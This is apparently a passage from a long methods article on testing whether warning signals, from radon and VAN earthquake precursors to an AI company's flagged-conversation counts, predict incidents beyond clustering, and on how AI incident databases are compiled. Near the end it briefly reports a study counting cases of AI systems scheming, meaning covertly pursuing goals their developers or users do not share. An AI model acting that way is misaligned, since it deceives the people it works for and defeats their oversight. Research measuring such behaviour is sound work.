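| 30 days | 39% | 40% / 20% | 36% / 36% | 61% / 36% | 49% / 35% |
| 100 days | 62% | 60% / 20% | 73% / 58% | 81% / 67% | 62% / 64% |

The forward p-values ranged from 0.08, for 100-day alarms within 30 kilometres, to 0.93. One result of 0.08 among 16 windows is unremarkable, so the radon signal failed the test. A second set of predictions used temperature, gas flow and other measurements from wells in Emilia-Romagna, and 20 of its 73 alarms succeeded. Random alarms did at least as well in 80% of 10,000 simulations.

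In the reverse direction, six of the 16 radon windows had a p-value of 0.0. Mulargia and colleagues concluded that the association was slightly stronger in reverse. They suggested that earthquakes and the ground movements after them crush the region's carbonate rock, which releases trapped radon. In a burst of earthquakes, radon released by one earthquake would then also appear to be a precursor of the next.

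That mechanism is plausible, but the reverse p-values look wrong. With seven-day alarms and a distance of 50 kilometres, the success rate is 13% in both directions, but the p-value is 0.65 forward and 0.0 in reverse. A p-value of 0.0 would mean that almost no random set of alarms reached 13%. That can't be right, because random alarms that cover 17% of the time should catch about 17% of the earthquakes on average. In all six windows with a reverse p-value of 0.0, the success rate is no higher than the coverage. The forward rate is higher than the reverse rate in 12 of the 16 windows and lower in only two. The study shows that radon failed as a warning, but its figures give little support to the claim that radon followed earthquakes.

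### Why failing means more than passing

Random alarms are easy to beat because they ignore clustering. The company's reacting signal scores 20 hits without predicting the start of any group, while Mulargia and colleagues' procedure would produce about three for comparison. Luen and Stark describe comparison with such random predictions as "straw-man". Philip Stark also co-wrote the radon study, and the two positions are consistent because a signal that can't beat random alarms does worse than an automatic alarm would and can reasonably be dropped. If the radon signal had passed, the next step would have been to check whether it only reflected earlier earthquakes. Michael's rule for models with too little clustering follows the same logic.

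A signal's failure is informative only if the record contains enough events. All the radon success rates within 15 kilometres are multiples of 20%, which suggests there were only five earthquakes, so few that even a good signal could easily fail.

The random alarms should also be subject to the same restrictions as the real ones. If a company's monitor was down for a month, no random alarms should start in that month, because no real ones could have. And if the real alarms come in bursts, placing the random ones independently makes their scores vary too little, just as counts of independent incidents vary less than counts of clustered ones.

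### Riedel's waiting-time test

Alarms have a fixed length, so a poor choice of length can hide a real relation. Riedel proposed a test that needs no alarms. It adds up the waits from each signal to the next event. If signals tend to come before events, the total should be unusually small.

Riedel considers a period of T days that ends with the last of N events, and assumes that the other N − 1 events are spread evenly at random. For a signal at time t, the average wait is

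(T/N) × [1 − (t/T)^N]

Adding this up for all M signals gives the expected total wait. Riedel would conclude that signals preferentially precede events if the observed total is much more than 2.5 standard deviations below the expected total. The same calculation with waits measured backwards, from each signal to the previous event, would test whether signals follow events.

The standard deviation is where the test goes wrong. With N = 1, the only event is the one that ends the period, so the wait is exactly T − t and its variance must be zero. The variance formula in Riedel's preprint instead gives T²/4 for a signal halfway through the period, a standard deviation of half the record. The correct variance, with x = t/T, is

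T² × [(N − 1)/(N²(N + 1)) − 2(N − 1)x^N/N² + 2x^(N+1)/(N + 1) − x^(2N)/N²]

which is zero when N = 1. The printed formula leaves out the second term, adds the last term instead of subtracting it, and squares the whole bracket.

A more serious problem is how to combine the waits. They are not independent, even if the signals occur at independent random times and one averages over those times, because every wait ends at an event in the same record. Riedel acknowledges the dependence for fixed signal times but says that this averaging removes it. Suppose there are two events, one at a random time and one at the end. If the first event falls halfway through the record, the average wait is T/4. If it falls near either end, there is one long gap and the average wait is nearly T/2, so all the signals tend to have longer waits.

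The correlation between any two waits is (N − 1)/(N(N + 3)). For ten events this is only 0.07, but it applies to every pair. With 30 signals, the variance of the total is 1 + 29 × 0.07, or about 3, times what it would be if the waits were independent. A tester who ignored the correlation would use a standard deviation about 1.7 times too small and would find too many worthless signals significant.

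### Holding the events fixed

The repair is to keep the events where they are and draw only the signal times at random, uniformly over the period. The event record then no longer varies, so the waits really are independent. Let the gaps between events be g₁, g₂ and so on, adding up to T. A random signal lands in gap gᵢ with probability gᵢ/T and then waits gᵢ/2 on average, so the mean wait is

m = Σ gᵢ² / (2T)

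and the variance of a single wait is Σ gᵢ³/(3T) − m². For M signals, the total wait has M times this mean and M times this variance. No assumption about how the events arose is necessary.

The gaps are squared because a random signal is more likely to land in a long gap. If the company's 30 incidents were evenly spaced over the 1,095 days, the mean wait would be 18 days. If they instead came in ten evenly spaced groups, with incidents on days 0, 2 and 4 of each, the gaps would be 2, 2 and 105.5 days. The mean wait would then be 51 days, because a random signal would nearly always land between groups.

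Even with this repair, a signal that only reacts to incidents can pass. If a signal comes one day after every incident, the waits to the next incident are 1, 1 and 104.5 days, an average of 35.5. For 30 independent signals, the standard deviation of the average is 5.7 days, so the result is 2.7 standard deviations below the expected 51. That passes Riedel's threshold, although the signal never warns of a new group. In the reverse-time test, which measures from each signal back to the previous incident, every wait is one day. That is nearly nine standard deviations below what chance would produce, which shows that the signal follows incidents.

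This false pass arises partly because the simulation treats 30 bunched signals as independent. A better simulation shifts the whole series of signals by one random amount and moves any that run past the end to the beginning, which keeps the bursts intact. In this example, about 35% of such shifts produce an average wait of 35.5 days or less, so the signal no longer passes. But a reacting signal can still pass some tests that use these shifts. If the groups came at irregular intervals, hardly any shift would give seven-day alarms 20 or more hits, so the signal would pass that test.

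#### Deleting signals after events

Riedel warns of another false pass that the reverse-time test doesn't catch. Suppose incidents occur exactly every 20 days and signals occur at random, so the mean wait from a signal to the next incident is ten days. Engineers mute the monitor for a week after each incident because they are dealing with the problem. The remaining signals all come in the last 13 days before the next incident, so their mean wait is 6.5 days. With 30 signals, this is 3.3 standard deviations below ten days, so the signals look like strong warnings.

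The engineers created the whole pattern by deleting signals, yet a reverse test makes the result look even better. The mean wait from a signal back to the previous incident is 13.5 days, longer than chance would produce, so signals seem to be less common after incidents and more common before them.

The tester can fix this by applying the same rule to the random signals, drawing them only from periods when the monitor was not muted. Their expected wait is then also 6.5 days, and the apparent warning disappears. The tester needs a record of what the engineers muted. If the engineers discarded some signals by judgement, as scientists may do when they decide that a disturbance was only an aftershock effect, nobody can reproduce the rule.

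### Event coincidence analysis

*Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* sets out a general version of these comparisons, which researchers in other fields now use. The user chooses a lag τ and a window ΔT. A signal and an event coincide if the event comes between τ and τ + ΔT days after the signal. The *precursor coincidence rate* is the share of events that coincide with at least one signal, and the *trigger coincidence rate* is the share of signals that coincide with at least one event.

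Despite their names, both rates measure how often a signal comes before an event, but they can differ considerably. Odenweller and Donner (2019), in *Disentangling synchrony from serial dependency in paired event time series*, imagine a signal that occurs at regular intervals, with two events in quick succession after every second signal. Every event then follows a signal, but only half of the signals are followed by an event. Swapping the labels "signal" and "event" gives two reverse rates, making four in all. Odenweller and Donner also leave out events so early in the record that no recorded signal could have preceded them, and make the matching correction for signals near the end.

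The method's software tests against Poisson processes by default. Shuffling the gaps between events preserves more of the clustering but needs many events. When a signal comes from applying a threshold to a continuous measurement, the method can generate artificial measurements with the same persistence as the real one and apply the threshold to those. This would suit the company's daily count of flagged conversations, where one high day tends to follow another. The test needs to account for clustering because, in Odenweller and Donner's simulations, making events more clustered in two linked series generally raised the coincidence rate, even though the strength of the link stayed the same.

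*Event coincidence analysis* compares the timing of 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemics between 1950 and 2009. About 20% of the epidemics had a flood in the same country within the month before, more than expected by chance under the Poisson model. The association was also significant for windows of 9 to 13 months. The paper cautions that both floods and epidemics cluster in the rainy season, so a flood in one rainy season could match an unrelated epidemic in the next. A reverse test, which checks whether epidemics precede floods, would help here because the seasons would produce that pattern too.

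#### A defence of VAN

The 2018 re-test of VAN used event coincidence analysis on signals and earthquakes from April 1987 to November 1989, roughly the period Mulargia and Gasperini studied. Its four significant lead times had p-values from 2.7% to 4.9%, and 26% to 32% of the earthquakes fell inside the windows. *Statistical Significance of Earth's Electric and Magnetic Field Variations Preceding Earthquakes* reports no reverse-time result.

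The paper uses the default Poisson test and argues that aftershocks are unlikely to matter. The largest aftershock is usually about 1.2 magnitude units smaller than its mainshock, and the earthquakes in the study span barely more than one unit. But the three earthquakes that followed the one of 18 May 1988 were all in the study area and met the study's minimum magnitude. Signals and earthquakes were interleaved that spring, and a Poisson test handles that pattern badly.

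The study also searched many combinations of lag and window, with lags of up to at least 58 days, and found five significant ones in which the precursor rate exceeded the trigger rate. To check whether such a search could succeed by chance, it repeated the analysis 30 times with random signal dates. Three of the 30 random sets had between one and five significant combinations. The paper does not report how many had five or more, which is the number needed for the comparison.

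The paper instead notes that some significant lags were consecutive in those three random sets but none were in the real data, and takes this as evidence of a physical mechanism. This reasoning is weak because a window from 3 to 9 days after a signal overlaps almost completely with one from 4 to 10 days, so a real lead time should usually show up at neighbouring lags too. The random dates also break up the bursts in the real signals, which included five on consecutive days in the autumn of 1988. To defend its claim convincingly, the paper would need to fix one lag and window, test them on later signals, and report the reverse rates as well.

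### A filter that staff tighten after incidents

Suppose the company's filter gives each conversation a risk score from 0 to 1 and normally flags those above 0.8. It flags about 100 conversations a day, and a daily count above 150 raises a seven-day alarm. After each incident, staff lower the threshold to 0.6 for a week. The count rises to 180 the next day, although users are behaving as before.

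This monitor is another form of the reacting signal, with the same 20 hits forward in time and 30 in reverse. The reverse-time test shows that something changes after incidents, but not whether the change comes from the staff or the users.

Unlike the VAN group, the company may be able to find out. If it keeps the risk scores, it can recalculate the daily count for all three years with the threshold fixed at 0.8. If the rise after incidents disappears, the staff caused it by lowering the threshold; otherwise, users really are making more risky requests, perhaps because they are copying the first incident. A real increase in risky requests may still help the company anticipate later incidents. The staff should also run the same version of the filter on every conversation, because an update that changes the scores would have the same effect as a lower threshold.

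If the company has deleted the scores, it can leave out the weeks of heightened sensitivity from both the real record and the random alarms. But 20 of the 30 incidents fall in those weeks, so only the ten first incidents remain. Keeping a log of every change to the filter is a much smaller burden than losing those incidents. The test also requires the time each incident happened, because if the log records only when someone discovered it, a signal that reacted to the incident can look like a warning.

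## Comparing a signal with a forecast made from past incidents alone

Anyone with the company's incident log can forecast incidents to some extent without a monitoring signal. The company's 30 incidents came in groups of three, so another incident is more likely in the days just after one than on ordinary days. A history-only forecast uses the log to estimate the probability of an incident each day or week, and a signal has skill only if adding it improves that forecast. Ogata (2013), in *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research*, sets the same standard for earthquake precursors. A model presented as using new information should predict better than the standard models of past seismicity.

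The right comparison is between the log with the signal and the log without it, not between the signal and the log. The company's seven-day automatic alarm catches 20 of the 30 incidents. A signal that caught only three, each the first in its group, would still be worth having, because the log gives no warning of a first incident.

### The Molchan diagram

Most alarm systems have an adjustable setting, such as the company's limit on flagged conversations. A lower limit produces more hits but also more coverage. The seismologist G. M. Molchan introduced a diagram that shows this trade-off for every setting. Its horizontal axis is coverage, τ, and its vertical axis is the miss rate, ν, the share of events outside every alarm.

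A system that never raises an alarm is at the top left (τ = 0, ν = 1), and one that always does is at the bottom right (τ = 1, ν = 0). Random alarms fall on average along the diagonal ν = 1 − τ, and a good signal's curve is well below it. The gain at any point is (1 − ν)/τ. In the first example, the company's alarms covered 20% of the time and missed half the incidents, so they are at (0.2, 0.5), with a gain of 2.5.

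*Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* (Zechar and Jordan, 2008) reduces the curve to one number, the *area skill score*, which is the area above the curve. A perfect signal scores 1, and random alarms score 1/2 on average.

One can also calculate the score event by event. As the limit is lowered, an alarm first includes each event at some coverage, and the score is 1 minus the average of these coverages. If the signal is worthless, each coverage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. With N independent events, the variance of the score is therefore 1/(12N).

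With ten incidents, the standard deviation is 0.09, and a signal needs a score of about 0.65 to pass at the 0.05 threshold. Thirty incidents would reduce the standard deviation to 0.05 if they were independent, but if they fell into ten tight groups, they would count as only ten and the standard deviation would stay at 0.09.

### Letting the history-only forecast measure coverage

Measuring coverage as a share of expected events, as for unequal base rates, can also account for clustering if the expected numbers come from a forecast that changes over time. *From Alarm-Based to Rate-Based Earthquake Forecast Models* (Shebalin, Narteau and Holschneider, 2012) defines coverage this way for any reference model. Alarms that add no information to the reference model then fall on the diagonal on average.

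The company's automatic alarm had a coverage of 10% and a gain of 6.7. A history-only forecast that accounted for the groups would place about 20 of the 30 expected incidents in the days under alarm. Re-weighted by that forecast, the alarm has a coverage of 67% and a gain of 1.

Re-weighting the coverage corrects the gain but not the p-value, because the binomial formula assumes that coverage is fixed before the incidents happen. The re-weighted coverage depends on when they happen.

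A signal's apparent skill also depends heavily on the reference it is compared with, as Zechar and Jordan's own test shows. They re-examined a ten-year experiment in predicting Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, using three models. Relative intensity is a smoothed map of where past earthquakes occurred. Pattern informatics uses pattern recognition to look for changes in seismic activity. The US Geological Survey's national hazard map combines smoothed past earthquakes with information about faults. When relative intensity was the reference, neither of the two more elaborate models did significantly better.

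*Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* repeats the analysis on the same data with the hazard map as the reference. Both relative intensity and pattern informatics then do significantly better than the map at settings that miss no more than half of the earthquakes. A test against the hazard map alone could therefore have shown a significant success for pattern informatics, even though the method had not beaten a smoothed map of old earthquakes.

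### ETAS as a reference

A fixed map cannot represent aftershocks, so seismologists who want a reference that includes them usually choose ETAS. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) calls it a standard model for testing hypotheses. In its basic form, the rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ K e^(α(M_i − M_0)) / (t − t_i + c)^p

This is the self-exciting process with a specific formula for the extra rate. M_i is the magnitude of each past earthquake, M_0 is a reference magnitude, and the other constants come from fitting the model to a catalogue. In a recent fit for Italy, p was about 1.09 and c was very small, so the extra rate ten days after an earthquake is about a twelfth of its value after one day.

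ETAS is a suitable history-only standard because it uses only previous earthquakes, as *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) points out. But ETAS has many versions, and a signal could beat a crude one without containing any new information. In *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025), a version whose background rate varied from place to place outperformed one with a single background rate. A signal that was simply stronger in seismically active areas might also beat the single-rate version.

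#### Two Italian comparisons

Two recent studies compared how well alarm methods and ETAS forecast Italian earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more. Both were *pseudo-prospective*, meaning the researchers chose the settings using data from earlier years and tested them on later years that had also already passed.

*Comparison between alarm-based and probability-based earthquake forecasting methods* (Biondini and Gasperini, 2023) tested two competing methods, FORE and EEPAS, on 27 earthquakes from 2012 to 2021. FORE raises an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 4.2 to 4.8, much like Kagan's automatic alarm. EEPAS treats every earthquake as a possible long-range precursor of larger ones. *Pseudo-prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy* (Biondini, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2025) used 34 earthquakes from 2005 to 2022 and added a method called BVAL, which uses the b-value, a measure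 of how common small earthquakes are relative to large ones. Some studies suggest that the b-value falls as stress builds up in the crust, so BVAL raises an alarm when it drops below 0.9.

To make ETAS the reference, both studies replaced coverage on the horizontal axis with the share of earthquakes that ETAS caught at that coverage. ETAS then lies on the diagonal and scores 0.5.

| Study | Method | Score against random alarms | Score against ETAS |
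|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | EEPAS | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 2023 | FORE | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 2023 | ETAS | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 2025 | BVAL | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 2025 | FORE | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 2025 | ETAS | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The EEPAS results show how much the choice of reference matters. EEPAS scores almost four standard deviations above 0.5 against random alarms, but it does far worse than ETAS. FORE's small lead in 2023 was within the margin of error, while its lead in 2025 was statistically significant.

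The 2025 result probably depends partly on how the researchers turned ETAS into alarms. They raised one whenever the expected rate in a map cell exceeded 1 earthquake per 100,000 days, and varied how long the alarms lasted. The average rate in the test was about 3 per 100,000 days per cell, so a cell could be quieter than average and still be under alarm. ETAS produced more than 1.6 million alarms in 18 years, compared with 782 for FORE. One-day ETAS alarms caught 33 of the 34 earthquakes but covered 21% of space and time.

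Biondini and colleagues take this as evidence that ETAS would cause "alarm fatigue". They also found that BVAL did better than ETAS when coverage was below 2–4%. Such a low threshold puts ETAS at a disadvantage at small coverage, because it doesn't separate the most dangerous days from the rest. A higher threshold would have reduced coverage while keeping the alarms with the highest rates. In the 2023 study, the threshold was 20 times higher and FORE had no significant lead.

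Even if FORE or BVAL clearly beat ETAS, that would not show that a warning signal adds information to a forecast made from past earthquakes alone. Both methods use the earthquake catalogue, so the studies compare different ways of using the same history. BVAL can raise an alarm only when a new earthquake updates the b-value, which happens most often during a burst. The studies also test each method against ETAS rather than in combination with it, so the scores don't show whether either method would improve an ETAS forecast.

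The 2025 study comes closer to answering that question when it combines BVAL with FORE, raising an alarm whenever either method does. With one-day alarms, the combination caught 23 earthquakes, compared with 16 for FORE alone, and coverage rose from 0.01% to 0.06%. With three-month alarms, it caught 26 instead of 25, and coverage rose from about 1% to 3.5%. The b-value therefore seems to add most to very short alarms, although some of the extra earthquakes may have been in bursts that ETAS would also have forecast.

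### Adding a signal to a model of past events

Shebalin and colleagues offer a simple way to combine alarms with a reference forecast. They multiply the forecast rate by one number inside alarms and another outside:

inside: (1 − ν)/τ  and  outside: ν/(1 − τ)

Suppose the company's history-only forecast places 20% of expected incidents during alarms, but half of the actual incidents occur then. The combined forecast multiplies the history-only rate by 2.5 during alarms and by 0.625 at other times. The expected total stays the same, since 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. For signals that vary in strength, Shebalin and colleagues use a separate multiplier for each range of strength. The method assumes that the multipliers will stay the same in future.

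One can then compare the combined forecast with the original by its *log-likelihood*:

log L = Σ log λ(t_i) − ∫ λ(t) dt

The first term raises a forecast's score for high rates at the times events happened. The second lowers the score for high rates overall, so a forecast can't do well just by predicting many events all the time. If the company has 30 incidents and half happen during alarms, the multipliers raise the log-likelihood by 15 × ln 2.5 + 15 × ln 0.625 = 6.7.

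Adding adjustable constants to a model nearly always improves its fit to past data, even if the constants are meaningless. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by requiring each added constant to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1. The company's alarms add one constant and easily meet that requirement. However, AIC does not correct for a search over many limits, so a test on new incidents would be much more convincing.

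#### Electric signals near Beijing

Ogata's LIN-LIN algorithm fits earthquake history and an outside signal together. In its general form the rate is

λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − t_i) + Σ h(t − s) x(s)

The first two terms are the self-exciting process. In the third, x(s) is the strength of the signal on an earlier day s, and h is how much the signal raises the incident rate after a given delay. Setting h to zero leaves a model that uses only past incidents, so comparing the fits with and without h tests whether the signal improves on that model.

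Researchers have applied models of this kind to electric signals similar to those in the VAN dispute. In *Statistical causal relationship between earthquake occurrences and the ultra-low frequency ground electric signals*, Zhuang, Ogata and Ma modelled the rate of earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 or more as a function of signal strength at four stations around Beijing, and tested the relationship with the AIC. A second conference paper, by Zhuang, Ogata and colleagues, applied a version of LIN-LIN to signals from four stations. In *Preliminary Analysis of Observations on the Ultra-Low Frequency Electric Field*, Zhuang, Vere-Jones and colleagues (2004) used about 20 years of observations by the China Seismological Bureau.

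This design avoids much of the argument over VAN. The researchers don't need to decide which earthquakes are aftershocks and delete them, because g raises the expected rate after every earthquake. They also don't need to choose a fixed alarm length, because h describes how the effect changes with delay.

The design depends on g having the right shape. Suppose real aftershocks continue for a month but the fitted g fades within a week. A signal that only reacts to earthquakes would then appear to predict the later aftershocks, because it would be compensating for what g left out.

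### A test that works like a bet

The area skill score and the AIC are designed for a finished record. A company running a live monitor will want to check the result every week and stop when the answer is clear, which a *sequential betting test* allows.

The company starts with one unit of imaginary capital. At the start of each week, the history-only forecast gives a probability p of at least one incident, and the forecast that also uses the signal gives a probability q. When the week is over, the company multiplies its capital by the ratio of the two probabilities for what happened:

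q/p after a week with an incident  and  (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a week without one

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, derive this ratio for comparing two probability forecasts. Whereas the gambling score for the RTP earthquake alarms adds up separate one-credit bets, this test carries all the capital forward. If the history-only forecast is right, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

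p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1

The capital can still grow by luck, but Ville's inequality limits how often. If the capital starts at one unit and every bet is fair, the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. Fair bets don't change the average capital, so if many gamblers each start with one unit and stop if they reach 20, their average stays at 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those gamblers alone would push the average above 1. Choe and Ramdas (2021) build their tests on this inequality in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*.

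Suppose the signal raises an alarm in ten weeks and incidents occur in four of them. The combined forecast gives 20% for each alarm week. If the history-only forecast gives 5%, the capital becomes

(0.20/0.05)⁴ × (0.80/0.95)⁶ = 256 × 0.357 ≈ 91

This is well above 20, so the company can reject the history-only forecast. If that forecast gives 15% instead, one unit grows to only 2.2 over the same ten weeks, which is weak evidence.

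These figures leave out weeks without an alarm, which is equivalent to assuming that both forecasts give the same probability in those weeks. A more realistic combined forecast would give a lower probability then, so that misses count against the signal. Suppose it gives 4% instead of 5% in 50 such weeks, three of which have an incident. Each week without an incident raises the capital by about 1%, and each miss reduces it by 20%. The final capital is then 76 instead of 91.

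#### Why clustering does no harm

This argument does not require incidents to be independent. The history-only probability can change every week in response to what has happened, and the bet stays fair as long as that probability is right given the past.

Suppose the four incidents came in consecutive weeks. A history-only forecast that accounts for clustering might give 5% in ordinary weeks but 40% in the week after an incident. If the combined forecast gives 20% throughout, it gains on the first incident but loses on the next three, when the history-only forecast is 40%. It recovers a little in the week after the last incident. The capital ends at about 0.28, compared with 91 against a constant 5% forecast. Measured against the constant forecast, the signal would have appeared to predict the whole burst.

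The test also needs no simulated events, so Luen and Stark's objection to fixed alarms does not apply. Choe and Ramdas call this approach "prequential", meaning that the test uses only the forecasts people made and the outcomes that followed.

#### Stopping early and trying several settings

Ordinary tests become unreliable if the analyst checks them repeatedly and stops at a good result. Henzi and Ziegel simulated 600 forecasts in which neither method was better. A standard test with a 5% threshold gave a false positive 12% of the time when the analyst could stop after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts as well as at the end. Ville's inequality holds no matter when the analyst stops, so checking the capital each week does not raise the false positive rate above 5%.

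Comparing a signal with a history-only forecast lowers the test's *power*, so it needs more data to detect real skill. If the true probability of an incident in alarm weeks is 20% and the history-only forecast gives 5%, the capital takes about 21 alarm weeks to reach 20 at its average rate of growth. If the forecast gives 15%, the capital takes about 330 alarm weeks. A company may never have enough incidents to confirm a modest improvement on a good history-only forecast.

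The company must fix q before each week begins. An overconfident q loses capital quickly, even if the signal contains some information. In a study of rain forecasts for four European airports, Henzi and Ziegel bet more cautiously by using a weighted average of the two forecasts' probabilities. Their betting tests and standard tests mostly led to the same conclusions.

The company can also test several settings at once by dividing its initial capital among them. With twenty combinations of limit and alarm length, each starts with 0.05 units, and the total must reach 20 units. If only one combination worked, it would have to multiply its share by about 400.

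### The baseline has to be right

The betting test assumes that the history-only forecast, the *baseline*, is correct, rather than that incidents are independent. Changing the baseline from 5% to 15% accounted entirely for the difference between 91 and 2.2, so a company that underestimates the risk in alarm weeks can easily mistake a worthless signal for a good one.

The 5% guarantee does not require p to equal the true probability exactly. When q is higher than p, the guarantee also holds if the true probability is below p, so a company can keep it by choosing a baseline that errs on the high side in alarm weeks. In weeks when q is lower than p, the baseline must err on the low side.

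Henzi and Ziegel also provide a version that tolerates some error in the baseline, because it tests only whether the baseline has the better Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an incident, 0 for none). With p = 5% and q = 20%, the baseline has the better expected score whenever the true probability is below the midpoint, 12.5%. Replacing p with 12.5% in the betting ratio tests that claim. The ten alarm weeks then give (0.20/0.125)⁴ × (0.80/0.875)⁶ ≈ 3.8 instead of 91. The record is therefore only weak evidence that 20% was a better forecast than 5%, although it is strong evidence that 5% was too low.

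Both versions test whether the baseline is at least as good in every week, so rejecting that claim shows only that the other forecast was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas consider this a sensible test when one person makes both forecasts and one forecast uses more information, as here. For unrelated forecasters, they prefer to test which is better on average. When they compared two sources of baseball forecasts over 25,165 games, the difference became clear only after about 10,000 games, and no company is likely to have 10,000 weeks of data.

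A company can check its baseline separately. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops betting tests of *calibration*. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, incidents happen in about 5% of the weeks to which it gives a 5% chance of an incident. Ogata describes a check for models such as ETAS that replaces the time of each event with the number of events the model predicted by then. If the model is right, these transformed times follow a Poisson process, so too many short gaps between them would mean that the model underestimates clustering.

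A baseline can pass these checks overall and still be wrong in the weeks when the signal raises an alarm. Suppose product launches raise both the signal and the number of incidents, and the baseline ignores launch dates. Its average error over three years could be small even though its probabilities for alarm weeks were far too low. The signal would then beat the baseline, although a calendar of launches might have done just as well. The company should therefore test the signal against a second baseline that includes launch dates, user numbers and anything else the company already knows.

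## What AI incident records contain and how they cluster

Every history-only forecast needs a record of past incidents. A company has its own log, but outsiders depend on public databases such as the AIID and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which both rely mainly on news reports.

### From news story to record

The AIID relies on people to submit articles. Most contributors submit ones they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident or belongs to one already on file. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka found between 1 and 58 reports per incident in a March 2025 copy of the database, and noted that the most active submitters were current or former editors.

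The number of records can therefore change because a few people have more or less time. For example, the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limited data collection rather than fewer incidents.

The OECD monitor is largely automated. A news platform supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may treat later coverage as a new event. Suppose a chatbot's advice injures someone on 1 March, a newspaper reports it the next day, the family sues on 20 March and the company responds on 2 April. AIID editors would normally record all of this as one incident, but the OECD monitor could record three, which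 would look like a small cluster.

The monitor held 9,218 incidents when the AIID held 1,460, partly because the monitor lists some incidents more than once. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

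### Six filters

An incident has to pass six filters to reach either database. Suppose the company's assistant helps a user write a message that tricks someone out of their savings.

1. Detection: the victim has to notice the fraud.
2. Attribution: someone has to recognise that AI was involved, although the message looks like any other.
3. Recording: someone has to make a record, and it has to survive. The company might delete the conversation after 30 days.
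4. Disclosure: a person who has the record has to report it. A bank may prefer to compensate the victim quietly.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report, which is less likely if it appears only in a local newspaper in a language other than English.
6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

An incident's chance of reaching the database is the product of its chances of passing each filter. If half of all frauds of this kind pass each of the six filters, only 1.6% reach the database. If 90% of fatal crashes involving driverless cars pass each one, 53% do, which is 34 times the share of frauds.

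Automatic monitoring does not guarantee detection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Attribution can also be incomplete. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. News stories about a scam may name the platform where it circulated but not the AI tool the scammer used. An analyst can't assign such incidents to a system, so the base rates for individual systems will be too low.

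### What a count measures

A count of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × chance that an incident is recorded

A rise in the count can come from any of them. AIID incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and one of the database's editors told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm per use from the amount of use. They estimated how many conversations involved US users seeking support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how many of those conversations included the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

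| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 |
| Harms those incidents represent | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of harmful responses grew. The estimates assume that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users, for which OpenAI has published figures. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that use grew while harm per use fell.

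The AIID could not have shown this, because its matching incidents rose sixfold while the harms they represent rose at least five-thousandfold. Of the 12 incidents in 2025, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests and three described wider patterns. Two of the three wider patterns account for almost all of the harms. One came from an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other from an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The OpenAI figure is a count of people at risk, whom a chatbot may not have harmed.

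Each of these records would carry the same weight as one person's suicide in a count of incidents, but the two would determine the result in a count of harms. Neither record suits a test of alarms, because neither describes an event with a particular date.

Some researchers look for incidents outside the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X. They looked for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that developers or users do not share, and for related behaviour. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. More discussion therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole increase, but growth in the use of AI agents might.

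### Checking the database against mandatory driving reports

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. These reports don't depend on journalists, so researchers can use them to check the AIID.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrowed an approach from disease surveillance. They defined six phases for a type of incident, from no known occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and under control. A rule then assigned each month to a phase, based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. They applied the rule separately to AIID incidents and to California's collision reports, and compared the results over 85 months. (The dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.)

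The phases matched in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

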